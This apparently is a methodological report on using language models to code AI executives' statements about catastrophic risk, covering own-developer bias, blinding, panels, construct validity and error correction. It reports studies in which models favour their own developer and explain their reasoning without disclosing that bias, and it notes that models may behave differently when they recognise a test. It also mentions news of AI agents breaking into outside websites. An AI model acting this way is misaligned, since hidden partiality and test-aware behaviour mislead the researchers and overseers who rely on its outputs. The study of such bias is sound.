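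Two scores can differ by a statistically significant amount even when their intervals overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap can mislead readers. Suppose Casey has 20 warnings and 20 dismissals, for a score of zero and an interval of −0.61 to 0.61. Casey's interval overlaps with Avery's, but the interval for the difference between their scores runs from 0.14 to 2.00, which excludes zero. A study that compares executives should therefore publish intervals for the differences.

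Even that interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that every claim is independent. If each executive's 40 claims came from five interviews, eight from each, and claims within an interview were as similar as the sampling plan assumed (ρ = 0.1), the interval would be about 30% wider, running from −0.15 to 2.28. Because that range includes zero, the results would no longer be enough to conclude that Avery expresses more concern than Casey. Resampling whole interviews instead of single claims accounts for this similarity without assuming a value for ρ, although five interviews are too few for it to work well.

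## When a language model rates its own developer's leaders

The sample includes the leaders of the companies that make Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek's models, which are all obvious choices for an LLM coder. If GPT codes Altman's statements, as it did in Koçak and colleagues' podcast study, part of the result may depend on who made the coder. Own-developer bias is a systematic difference between how a model codes its own developer's people and how other coders code them. Confidence intervals don't account for this bias, because a model can make the same error in every interview, and resampling the interviews reproduces it.

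### Where the circularity comes from

A model may favour its developer because of its training. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, point to a tension in the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour. Under it, Claude should be even-handed on political subjects but also careful not to cause Anthropic reputational harm. Favouritism could also arise by accident, for example if a company trains a model on internal documents in which employees praise the company.

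Any developer's model may also recognise a quotation and code it based on the speaker's reputation instead of the words. Journalists have repeated Altman's "lights out for all of us" so often that a model can probably identify him even with his name removed.

Training on a developer's account of AI risk could affect how a model codes statements, even if the model doesn't favour that developer's leaders. Suppose Claude has learned from Anthropic's documents that AI is dangerous but that careful development can make it safe. It might then treat Amodei's "with the right choices, we can make them very small" as background fact and code it as taking no position, when the codebook counts it as minimising risk. It would make the same mistake if a rival used the same words.

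A model's answers about AI risk in general may influence how it codes other people's statements. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Loss of control over AI was the likeliest cause in 88% of the models' answers, and malicious use almost never was.

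Kauk thinks that these answers mostly reflect training data and alignment choices, and did not test whether they affect coding, though they plausibly could. If a model treats 10% as the ordinary view, it may rate an executive who gives that figure as moderately concerned, while a sceptical human coder would rate the same executive as alarmed. It may also give lower ratings to an executive who worries mainly about terrorists using AI. Comparing models would not reveal such errors if every model made them, and their answers to this question are becoming more alike. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points for models released before March 2026 and 3.4 for later ones.

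| Source of circularity | Does removing names help? | Would comparing developers' models reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring the developer | Yes, unless the model recognises the speaker | Usually |
| Recognising the speaker | Only for little-known speakers and statements | No, if the models have learned the same reputation |
| Learning the developer's account of risk | No | Partly, if developers' accounts differ |
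| The model's general answers about AI risk | No | No, if the models give similar answers |

### Which way the bias would run

A model biased towards its developer could rate the company's chief as either more or less concerned about AI risk. A high score may suggest a responsible leader who takes the danger seriously, but it may also suggest an alarmist or someone who exaggerates the product's power. Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety, so a flattering score for Amodei would probably be high. It would probably be low for Mensch, who accuses larger companies of exaggerating existential risk, and could be either for Altman.

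Evidence that a model speaks well of its developer doesn't show whether its concern ratings will be too high or too low. Researchers should test for errors in both directions rather than subtract a standard correction. They can get a hint of the likely direction by removing the names and asking the model, in separate requests, how concerned each statement is and how good an impression it gives of the speaker. If the more concerned statements also give the better impression, favouritism would probably raise the concern ratings.

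### Tests of own-developer bias

No published study appears to have measured own-developer bias in the coding of executives' statements, but several have measured it in related tasks. In the largest study, Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompts, including one about how the story reflected on the company's chief executive and another about whether it was a reason to change the leadership. Other models scored the replies from 1 to 5 for tone, content and completeness.

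In this study, partiality is how much more favourable a company's models were about their own company than about other companies. The calculation adjusts for how bad each story was and how positive each model was overall. A partiality of 1 would mean that the models' replies were wholly favourable about their own company and wholly unfavourable about the rest.

| Company | Partiality | 95% interval |
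|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

On the judges' five-point scale, xAI's partiality amounts to about 0.6 points and OpenAI's to about 0.14. An effect of 0.14 would hardly matter in a comparison of Amodei with Zuckerberg, but it could account for a small difference between Amodei and Altman.

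The judges' result is more relevant to coding because the judges applied a written rubric to a text. The instructions named the company in the story, but Finke and Casper did not tell the judges which model had written each reply. The judges showed no detectable partiality when the company was their own developer. The estimates ran from −0.005 to 0.016, and every interval included zero. This suggests that a model may be less biased when it follows a rubric than when it gives its opinion. But the judges rated how favourable a reply was, and a model could do that fairly and still misjudge how worried its developer's chief executive sounds.

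Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether telling an LLM that it is a particular model changes which model it favours. They gave models two names and a list of good and bad words, and asked them to write one of the names after each word. When GPT-4o was told nothing about its identity, it showed no significant preference between "GPT" and "Gemini". When told it was ChatGPT, it favoured GPT in 94% of its answers, pairing GPT with good words and Gemini with bad ones. When told it was Gemini, it favoured GPT in 0.2%.

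The assigned identity also changed how the models treated chief executives.

| Model and comparison | Share favouring its own chief when told its true identity | Share when told it was the rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: Altman over Amodei | 80% | 67% |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Pichai | 38% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 96% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Amodei | 97% | 96% |

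The last difference was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4o preferred Pichai to Altman even when it had the correct identity, so an executive's general reputation can matter more than who made the model. Pairing names with pleasant words also differs greatly from applying a codebook. In a more realistic test, the models rated job candidates and software proposals on seven-point scales. They usually favoured the option that matched their assigned identity, often by less than a quarter of a point.

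Researchers should therefore leave the model's identity out of the prompt. That may not be enough with newer models, which can often identify their developer without help. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found Claude models mentioning that they worked for Anthropic while reasoning about a user's question.

In one test, the user asked for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years and mentioned a possible investment in an AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. In a second test, the user quoted a tweet arguing that language models would not lead to human-level AI and asked how likely it was that any company would prove this wrong. The tweet tagged one AI company, which should have made no difference, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave answers more favourable to the technology when the tag was Anthropic's.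 GPT models showed no bias for or against their own developer on either question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

Reading a model's explanations will not reliably expose such a bias. On the investment question, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said it had affected the estimate. On the tweet question, it usually didn't mention one. A researcher who checks the reasoning behind a few of Claude's codes for Amodei could easily find nothing wrong.

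Betley and colleagues also tested grading, which is closer to content coding. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write four answers to each question, then labelled the answers at random with the names of four other models. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, working as a coding agent, to pick the best answer to each mathematics question. It chose the answer labelled "claude-opus-3" 37% of the time and the one labelled "gpt-4o" 26% of the time. Without bias, each label would have won 25% of the time. GPT-5.4 chose the "gpt-4o" label more often than "claude-opus-3" on general questions but not on mathematics. Both graders also tended to choose the names of more capable models, so some of the effect may come from associating those names with better answers.

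Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, found a similar pattern in product recommendations. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked their own companies' products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified, and OpenAI's models did so most. These results differ from the findings of no bias for Google in news stories and for GPT in forecasts, so researchers can't assume that a developer's models that were unbiased in another task will also be unbiased in coding statements.

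GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old. Finke and Casper found detectable partiality in models from four companies. The newest models they tested from those companies were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have since been replaced by models such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The newest models in the study tended to be the least partial. Developers may have reduced the problem, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test and behaving differently in it. Researchers can only know how biased a current model is on this task by testing it on the task itself.

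### What a speaker's name does to the coding

Names can distort coding even when the coder has no connection to the speaker. In a 2018 experiment, the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer gave ten people 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election programmes. They replaced the original party names with a randomly chosen party, or none, for each statement. Coders were more likely to call a statement positive about immigration if it carried the Green Party's name, and negative if it carried the far-right Freedom Party's. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

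Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with two GPT and two Llama models, all now superseded. The models also reacted to the centrist parties' names. Under the same statistical method, the Green label raised the chance of a "positive" code by 46 percentage points for the models and 22 points for people. A method that ignored differences between the statements gave an increase of only 14 points for the models. The label clearly made the models' coding more positive, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

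A party's name can help coders interpret its statements. A call for a "modern and objective" immigration policy probably means something different coming from a far-right party than from the Greens. But if coders use what they know about executives in the same way, the study will partly measure reputations instead of words. It will also tend to miss changes in what executives say, because reputations change more slowly.

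A speaker's nationality can also affect a model's ratings. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on subjects such as vaccination and Taiwan. The models came from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, and newer ones have since overtaken them all. Each model rated every statement without a source and with nine different sources, for 192,000 ratings in all. Average agreement was above 90% when the prompt gave no source. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, at about 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international politics.

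In one case, DeepSeek's model rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The reason given in its output was that a Chinese person should support Beijing's position. An LLM coder could make a similar mistake with the three heads of Chinese companies in the sample, by coding the position expected of them instead of the one they stated.

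The same study gives another reason not to assume that bias is always flattering. Three of the four models agreed with a statement less when the prompt said they had written it themselves than when it gave no source. The fourth, OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed slightly more.

*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of the research, recommends asking a model to evaluate a text twice, with and without the source. A researcher can do this with a few hundred claims and compare the two sets of codes for each executive. A stronger test copies the Austrian experiment by attaching executives' names at random to little-known statements about AI. The words stay the same, so any consistent difference between the codes for "Altman" and "Amodei" comes from the names. Famous quotations won't work, because the model may notice that the name is wrong.

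### Instructions to be neutral

Adding "be neutral and unbiased" to the prompt doesn't remove the bias. In the tests with job candidates and software, Lehr and colleagues estimated that the models favoured the option matching their assigned identity 65.6% of the time. With an instruction to be neutral, the figure was 64.9%.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, examined why instructions to ignore information fail. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, both since superseded, 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared the models' answers with and without the person's race and gender in the text. Telling the models to ignore race and gender reduced some of the average differences between groups, but it moved individual answers further from the ones the models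 gave without that information. For GPT-4.1, the average distance rose from 3.9 to 4.6 on a logarithmic scale. Asking GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without the information raised the distance to 9.2.

When GPT-4.1 had already seen the original, showing it a version with the details removed also left a distance of 7.3. A fresh copy of the model that received only the edited version could not use the missing details. For executives' statements, this means removing names before the text reaches the model, because it isn't enough to ask the model to remove them and then code the result in the same conversation.

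The grading experiment by Betley and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Telling the models to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the effect of the labels for Claude but not for GPT. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, which kept the labels out of view, removed it for both.

### Blinding and recognisable speakers

Blinding means removing the speaker's name, company and other identifying cues before coding. In an interview transcript, the researcher would replace "Altman" with "the speaker", "OpenAI" with "the speaker's company" and "ChatGPT" with "the company's product", and make the same changes in the interviewer's questions. Blinding is worth doing, but it often won't hide who is speaking.

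In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. It also identified the writers of all 15 recent stories by authors with more than a million ratings on Goodreads. Those stories appeared after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised them.

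Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of stories by writers it said it knew well, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it didn't know. Models have certainly seen a lot of text by and about Altman, Musk and Amodei, and probably far less from Liang Wenfeng. Blinding may therefore conceal the identities of less prominent executives but not famous ones, so reputation would affect some scores in a study and not others.

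The writer of a short text is harder to identify. On another set of private reviews, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of full reviews but only 31% of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write. A single claim from an interview would probably be even harder to attribute, unless it were a well-known quotation. However, an LLM coder needs the surrounding paragraphs to work out what a claim refers to, and those paragraphs make the speaker easier to recognise. Researchers should provide only as much context as the codebook requires.

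Paraphrasing the text gave only partial protection in the study because the content still contained clues. It would also be a bad idea when analyzing executives' statements, since rewording can easily turn "might" into "could" or drop an "if", and the analysis depends on those words. In finance, earlier work similarly found that neither masking details nor telling models to respect historical dates stopped them from recalling past economic figures, according to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025).

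Blinding can also remove information that a coder needs. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used models to estimate the chance of a credit downgrade from company earnings calls. The estimates were less accurate when the researchers removed names, numbers and other details. More than half of the loss in accuracy arose because a model cited the same passage but interpreted it differently without those details. For example, an announcement of 10,000 redundancies may be a bad sign at a struggling shop chain but a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company.

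That finding only partly applies here. A company's identity is legitimate evidence about its credit, but the codebook doesn't allow coders to use an executive's reputation, so some of the lost information is what blinding should remove. However, replacing the name in Musk's "Dario is right" with "[NAME]" makes the statement meaningless. Descriptive replacements such as "the head of a rival AI company" keep more of the meaning. Numbers and dates should stay in the text because coders have to record probabilities and deadlines.

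A researcher can measure how well the blinding worked by sending the model each blinded claim again after the coding, in a new request, and asking it to name the likeliest speaker and state its confidence. With ten executives in the sample, a few correct guesses would be expected by chance, but a high success rate for Amodei would mean that his statements were not effectively blinded. If Claude and another model disagree about Amodei's claims mainly where Claude recognises him, own-developer bias becomes a more likely explanation. This isn't proof, because the claims a model recognises may also be the most dramatic ones.

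### Panels, outside models and human coders

Averaging ratings from several developers' models dilutes own-developer bias. If Claude rates Amodei 0.3 too high and two other models rate him correctly, the average is only 0.1 too high. A panel like Corti and Siraj's, with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has this advantage, but it doesn't protect every leader's ratings equally. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Pichai would each have one model from their own company on such a panel, and Zuckerberg would have none.

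Alternatively, researchers can exclude the model made by each executive's own company. Claude and Gemini would then rate Altman, and GPT and Gemini would rate Amodei. But if Claude tends to give higher ratings than GPT, this will raise Altman's score relative to Amodei's. Researchers can adjust for this by comparing how the models rate executives who have no connection to any of the models' developers.

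Using models from uninvolved developers might be simpler, but few are available, because the sample covers the makers of nearly all the leading models. One uninvolved developer is Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi. But when Desai and colleagues asked their three best-performing models which company's model had written each text, all three attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training its models on Claude's output. If Kimi learned its style that way, it may also have learned some of Claude's judgements.

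The problem is smaller in a study that compares only two people. A study of Altman and Amodei can use a model from Meta or Alibaba, where neither man works, and Finke and Casper found no partiality in either company's models. A competitor's model could still be biased against both men, but that would matter less if the bias affected them equally.

Using human coders avoids the problem of a model rating its own developer's leaders. But human coders have opinions about Musk, and the Austrian experiment shows that names influence people too, so they should work from blinded text where possible. They should also not use chatbots to help, because that would bring back the models' biases. Three people can code all of the sampling plan's sentences on catastrophic risk, so a study of this size can base its main comparison on human codes and use models only to measure salience. A larger study can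 have people code a random sample (the human reference set) and use it to correct the models' results.

### Having models rate each other's chiefs

The most direct test for own-developer bias is to have each company's model rate both companies' chiefs. Suppose models A and B rate the same blinded statements for expressed concern on a scale from 1 to 5, with these averages:

| | A's chief | B's chief | Difference |
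|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Both models rate A's chief as more concerned, but model A finds a much larger difference. The gap between the two differences is called the interaction:

Interaction = (3.4 − 2.6) − (3.0 − 2.8) = 0.6

To interpret this number, assume that each average has three parts:

Average rating = speaker's expressed concern + model's general tendency to rate high or low + own-developer bias

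The last part applies only when a model rates its own chief. Subtracting one rating from the other within each row removes that model's general tendency. Model A's difference is the real difference between the chiefs plus A's bias, and model B's is the real difference minus B's bias. Subtracting model B's difference from model A's removes the real difference and leaves the sum of the two biases, which is 0.6.

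The four ratings can't show how much each model contributes to that sum. All of these combinations fit them perfectly:

| Model A's bias | Model B's bias | Real difference between the chiefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Averaging the two models' ratings gives a difference of 0.5, which is correct only if their biases are equal. In the last row, model A overstates how concerned its own chief is, and model B understates how concerned its own chief is. In that case, B's chief is actually more concerned than A's, although both models rate A's chief as more concerned.

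An interaction of zero does not prove that the models are fair either. If model A rates its developer's leader 0.4 too high and model B rates its own developer's leader 0.4 too low, the biases add up to zero. The difference between the two leaders is then the same in both models' ratings, but it is wrong by 0.4. This could easily happen if one company's reputation depends on taking the danger seriously and the other's depends on sounding calm.

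The comparison also cannot detect a bias that the models share. If both had rated A's chief 0.5 higher because of his reputation, model A's ratings would have been 3.9 and 2.6 and model B's would have been 3.5 and 2.8, but the interaction would still be 0.6.

An outside coder helps separate the two biases. Suppose a third model, or a team of people, rates the chiefs 3.1 and 2.7, a difference of 0.4. If the outside coder is fair to both chiefs, model A's bias is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and model B's is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. People are a better choice than a third model because they are less likely to share the models' errors, but they should rate the statements without seeing the models' answers.

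With ten executives and several models, the researcher can estimate a separate bias for each company, using the other companies' models for comparison. Finke and Casper used a statistical model of this kind for their news stories. Hassabis and Pichai should both count as Google's leaders.

The estimates will be imprecise. The sampling plan provides about 120 claims on catastrophic risk per executive, or roughly eight from each of 15 documents. The margin of error for the interaction is about ±0.33 points if the two models' disagreements about individual claims have a standard deviation of one point and are as correlated within a document as the plan assumes sentences are (ρ = 0.1). If Claude and GPT were as partial in coding as they were in discussing news stories, their biases would add up to about 0.33 points, which a study this size could easily miss.

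A large interaction may have a cause other than favouritism. Developer A's chief may use many conditions, such as "if we get this wrong", and model A may treat conditions as weaker hedges than model B does. Model A would then rate him higher even without own-developer bias, but it would also rate other executives' conditional warnings higher. The researcher should therefore compare the two models' ratings of those warnings. If they agree, own-developer bias is the better explanation, and the study should report the chief's score without model A's ratings.

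## Checking the scores and allowing for coding error

Researchers should first check construct validity, which is whether a score measures the concept it is named after, because scores can be perfectly repeatable and free of favouritism and still measure the wrong thing. They should then estimate how much the remaining coding errors could have changed their conclusions.

### Concern in texts and in surveys

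The European Commission's consultation on regulating AI, which began in 2020, lets researchers compare what respondents wrote with how they answered a survey. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, collected 857 submissions from companies, public authorities, charities, academics and citizens. For 348 of them, the respondent had also rated its concern about safety and about rights, and the importance of explainability (being able to find out how an AI system reached a result). Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored each text on the same three subjects from 0 to 5.

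The model scored every text five times, and the scores agreed almost perfectly across runs. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between numerical scores and is 1 when they agree perfectly, was at least 0.994 for each subject. But the text scores had almost no relationship to the survey answers.

| Subject | Correlation between text score and survey answer |
|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 |
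| Rights | 0.18 |
| Explainability | 0.10 |

With 348 pairs, the 95% interval for the safety correlation runs from about −0.08 to 0.13, so there may be no relationship. The model's scores also failed to separate the subjects. The rights score correlated almost as strongly with the survey's explainability answers (0.16) as with the survey's rights answers.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point out that the question in the prompt was whether the text talked about safety risks, while the question in the survey was how concerned the respondent was about them. The first question is mostly about salience. A trade association may write pages about safety rules because they affect its members, without being especially worried about the risks. The survey answers may also have clustered near the top of the scale, which would leave little variation for a text score to match.

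A second prompt told the model to predict the survey answers, but the correlations still ranged only from 0.05 to 0.16. The wording may still be partly to blame, because the new prompt reserved the top score for texts in which the subject was the central theme and so still partly measured salience. The study therefore leaves open whether texts contain information about concern, but it does show that near-perfect agreement between runs is no evidence of validity.

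Business associations' scores differed most between the text and the survey. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina standardised the scores, combined the three subjects, and subtracted each respondent's survey score from its text score. The average difference was +1.0 for 38 business associations (95% interval 0.68 to 1.33) and −0.7 for 15 public authorities (−1.32 to −0.07). Relative to the other respondents, business associations voiced more concern in text than in the survey. An association with an average text score and an unusually low survey score would also have a positive difference.

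This could mean that business associations exaggerate their concern in public to look responsible. It could also mean that they employ professional writers who cover every topic the Commission is likely to care about. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina say their design can't distinguish between such explanations. They don't treat the survey as the truth either, since respondents may also give the answers they think they should.

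Company heads rarely answer surveys, so a researcher usually can't make this comparison for them. Even if they did, an answer given under an executive's own name would be another public statement. But the mistake in the prompt is easy to repeat. A model asked how much a text discusses catastrophic risk would consistently give Mensch a high "concern" score for his dismissals.

### Checks that don't need a survey

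A study of expressed concern only has to show that its scores capture what the words express, and readers can judge that. The researcher can show pairs of blinded passages to people who have never seen the codebook and ask which passage in each pair sounds more concerned about catastrophe. If their choices often contradict the scores, the codebook probably measures something other than expressed concern.

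Another good test is to edit the statements. The researcher takes 50 real warnings and makes several versions of each. Changing "could" to "will" should raise the score. Adding a sentence about curing diseases, or two paragraphs about data centres, should leave it unchanged. If the extra paragraphs change the score, the score partly measures length or salience. This test takes little effort, and the researcher knows the right answer in advance because they made the changes.

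The score should also be distinct from simpler measures. If concern scores correlate at 0.9 with the number of sentences about risk, they add little to a simple count of those sentences. With only ten executives, the researcher should calculate such correlations across documents as well as across people.

Researchers can check the scores, to a limited extent, against letters that executives have signed. The chief executive of Z.ai signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a score based only on his other statements should still show at least some concern. One such case is weak evidence that the scores are right, but if his score placed him among the deniers, the researcher would need to explain why.

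### Why companies sound alarms

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both called for regulation and independent testing of advanced AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, asked what their companies stood to gain.

In the story's strategic reading, the warnings helped the companies before expected share offerings and the American midterm elections, and let them shape the rules for their own technology. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), a version of the same story, quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook. He argued that the largest companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller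 competitors.

There is also a good case that the warnings are sincere. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Musk's 2014 warning and Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world predate OpenAI. Warnings also carry political risks. Donald Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", and Anthropic told investors that its stance on safety could bring retaliation.

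The strategic reading rests mainly on outsiders' opinions about motives, and evidence that a company benefits from a warning doesn't show that it gave the warning for that reason. The companies' replies come from spokespeople with an interest in looking sincere. OpenAI's pause is better evidence than its words because delay is expensive, although a pause can also improve a company's reputation. An executive can easily be frightened and also know that saying so is good for business.

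The timing of the September warnings doesn't show whether executives spoke out of fear or calculation. The warnings came after an Anthropic engineer resigned in alarm and several companies' AI agents broke into outside websites, but also shortly before an election and Anthropic's share offering.

Coders should give a warning the same label whether they read it as sincere or strategic, and they should not treat vagueness as a sign of strategy. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's appendix describes strong rhetoric with few specifics as a signature of strategic positioning, but a sincere person who is unsure how a disaster would happen will also be vague.

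A researcher can test part of Rolfes's claim by looking at which rules executives ask for. Executives who want to shut out smaller competitors should favour rules that are expensive for every developer, such as a licence for all models. Rules that apply only to the largest models would mostly burden their own companies. The action field can show which kind each executive supports, though a sincere executive might also favour rules for every developer because they think small developers are dangerous too.

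### How coding errors change a comparison

Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurately a coder applies a yes-or-no label. If the label is "warning", sensitivity is the share of real warnings that the coder labels as warnings, and specificity is the share of other statements that the coder does not label as warnings.

Suppose warnings make up 20% of statements by Dana and 10% of statements by Ellis, two hypothetical executives. A language model codes both sets with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. It correctly labels 80% of Dana's warnings, or 16% of all her statements, and mislabels 10% of her other statements as warnings, which adds 8%. Her observed share is therefore 24%. The same calculation gives Ellis 8% + 9% = 17%.

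| | Dana | Ellis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of warnings | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Observed share, same error rates for both | 24% | 17% | 7 points |
| Observed share, specificity of 0.95 for Dana only | 20% | 17% | 3 points |

When the error rates are the same for both speakers, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.7 here. Such errors don't reverse the difference as long as the coder does better than chance.

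Unequal error rates are a more serious problem. In the last row, the model makes fewer mistakes on Dana's statements, and the difference falls to 3 points. Dana's figure is exactly right because the false alarms and missed warnings cancel out, but the comparison is badly wrong. If the model's specificity for Dana were 0.99, her observed share would be 16.8% and Ellis would appear slightly more concerned than she is. If specificity were 0.95 only for Ellis, the difference would grow to 11.5 points.

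Own-developer bias can cause unequal errors, but they can also arise without favouritism. If Ellis often talks about ordinary cyberattacks, the model has more chances to misclassify a remark as a warning of catastrophe. Translated statements or an unusual style of hedging could have the same effect.

A researcher who knows the error rates can work backwards to the true share:

True share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

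For Dana in the first case, this gives (0.24 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.20. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by writing the observed share as correct detections plus false alarms and solving for the true share.

Researchers can estimate the error rates by comparing the model's labels with human labels on a reference set, but they should do so separately for each executive. Correcting with the same error rates for everyone only divides the observed difference by a fixed number. In the unequal case above, using a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for both speakers would turn the observed difference of 3 points into 4.3, when the true difference is 10.

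Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a shared correction can make an estimate much worse. Language models marked answers to biology questions from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. One of the marking models, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its uncorrected marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened this gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Separate corrections for each model gave a difference near zero, but the interval ran from about −64 to +53 points because Mistral's marking of Gemma's answers was barely better than guessing.

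Small reference sets can hide differences in error rates. If people code 200 of each executive's statements, Ellis's set will contain about 20 warnings, and the margin of error for the model's sensitivity on Ellis would be about 17 percentage points. The margin for the difference in specificity between Dana and Ellis would be about 5.5 points, so the study could easily miss the five-point difference that distorted the results so much in the example. Fiedler therefore warns that finding no clear difference in error rates does not make a shared correction safe.

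### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including stance, ideology and hate speech, and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels, using several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels.

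The best models then available led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest models about 50%. Each figure averages two error rates. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a tiny change in the numbers can make a result gain or lose statistical significance. The models are also old, and current ones would probably do better. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, which made the tasks easier. A study of executives' statements can't remove the hedged ones, because they are a large part of its subject.

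The risk depended heavily on the task, ranging from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks on ideology and framing. It was highest for results close to the significance threshold. The model's labelling accuracy mattered less, and prompt style, such as length, accounted for less than 1% of the variation the analysis could explain. All the factors together explained only about 15% of the total variation, so a researcher can't reliably predict which results will be wrong. High agreement between human coders did not predict a lower risk.

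No style of prompt was much safer than another, but individual choices often changed individual results. When the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one 94% of the time, and 70% of the time even with only the seven best models. Someone who wanted to show that Altman had become less concerned could therefore try a few reasonable set-ups and report the one that gave that result, without readers seeing anything wrong.

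Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers write down their models, prompts and tests before they start, and report every combination they try. A study of executives could choose three models and three prompts in advance and publish all nine results. If Altman's score drops from 2023 to 2025 in eight of them, the finding doesn't depend on a lucky choice of model or prompt. All nine could still share a mistake, so the study also needs human labels.

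### Using a human reference set to correct the result

Two newer methods correct a result directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Both need a human reference set.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, starts from the human codes and adjusts them using the model's labels:

Corrected share = human share in the reference set + (model's share in the other statements − model's share in the reference set)

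Suppose people find warnings in 18% of the reference set, and the model finds them in 22% of the same statements and 24% of the rest. The reference set probably contains slightly fewer warnings than the rest, so the corrected share is 18% + (24% − 22%) = 20%. If the model wrongly flags too many statements, it does so in both samples, and the subtraction removes the excess. The method works for any model, but a more accurate model gives a narrower interval.

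Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, corrects each label:

Corrected label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) ÷ probability of selection

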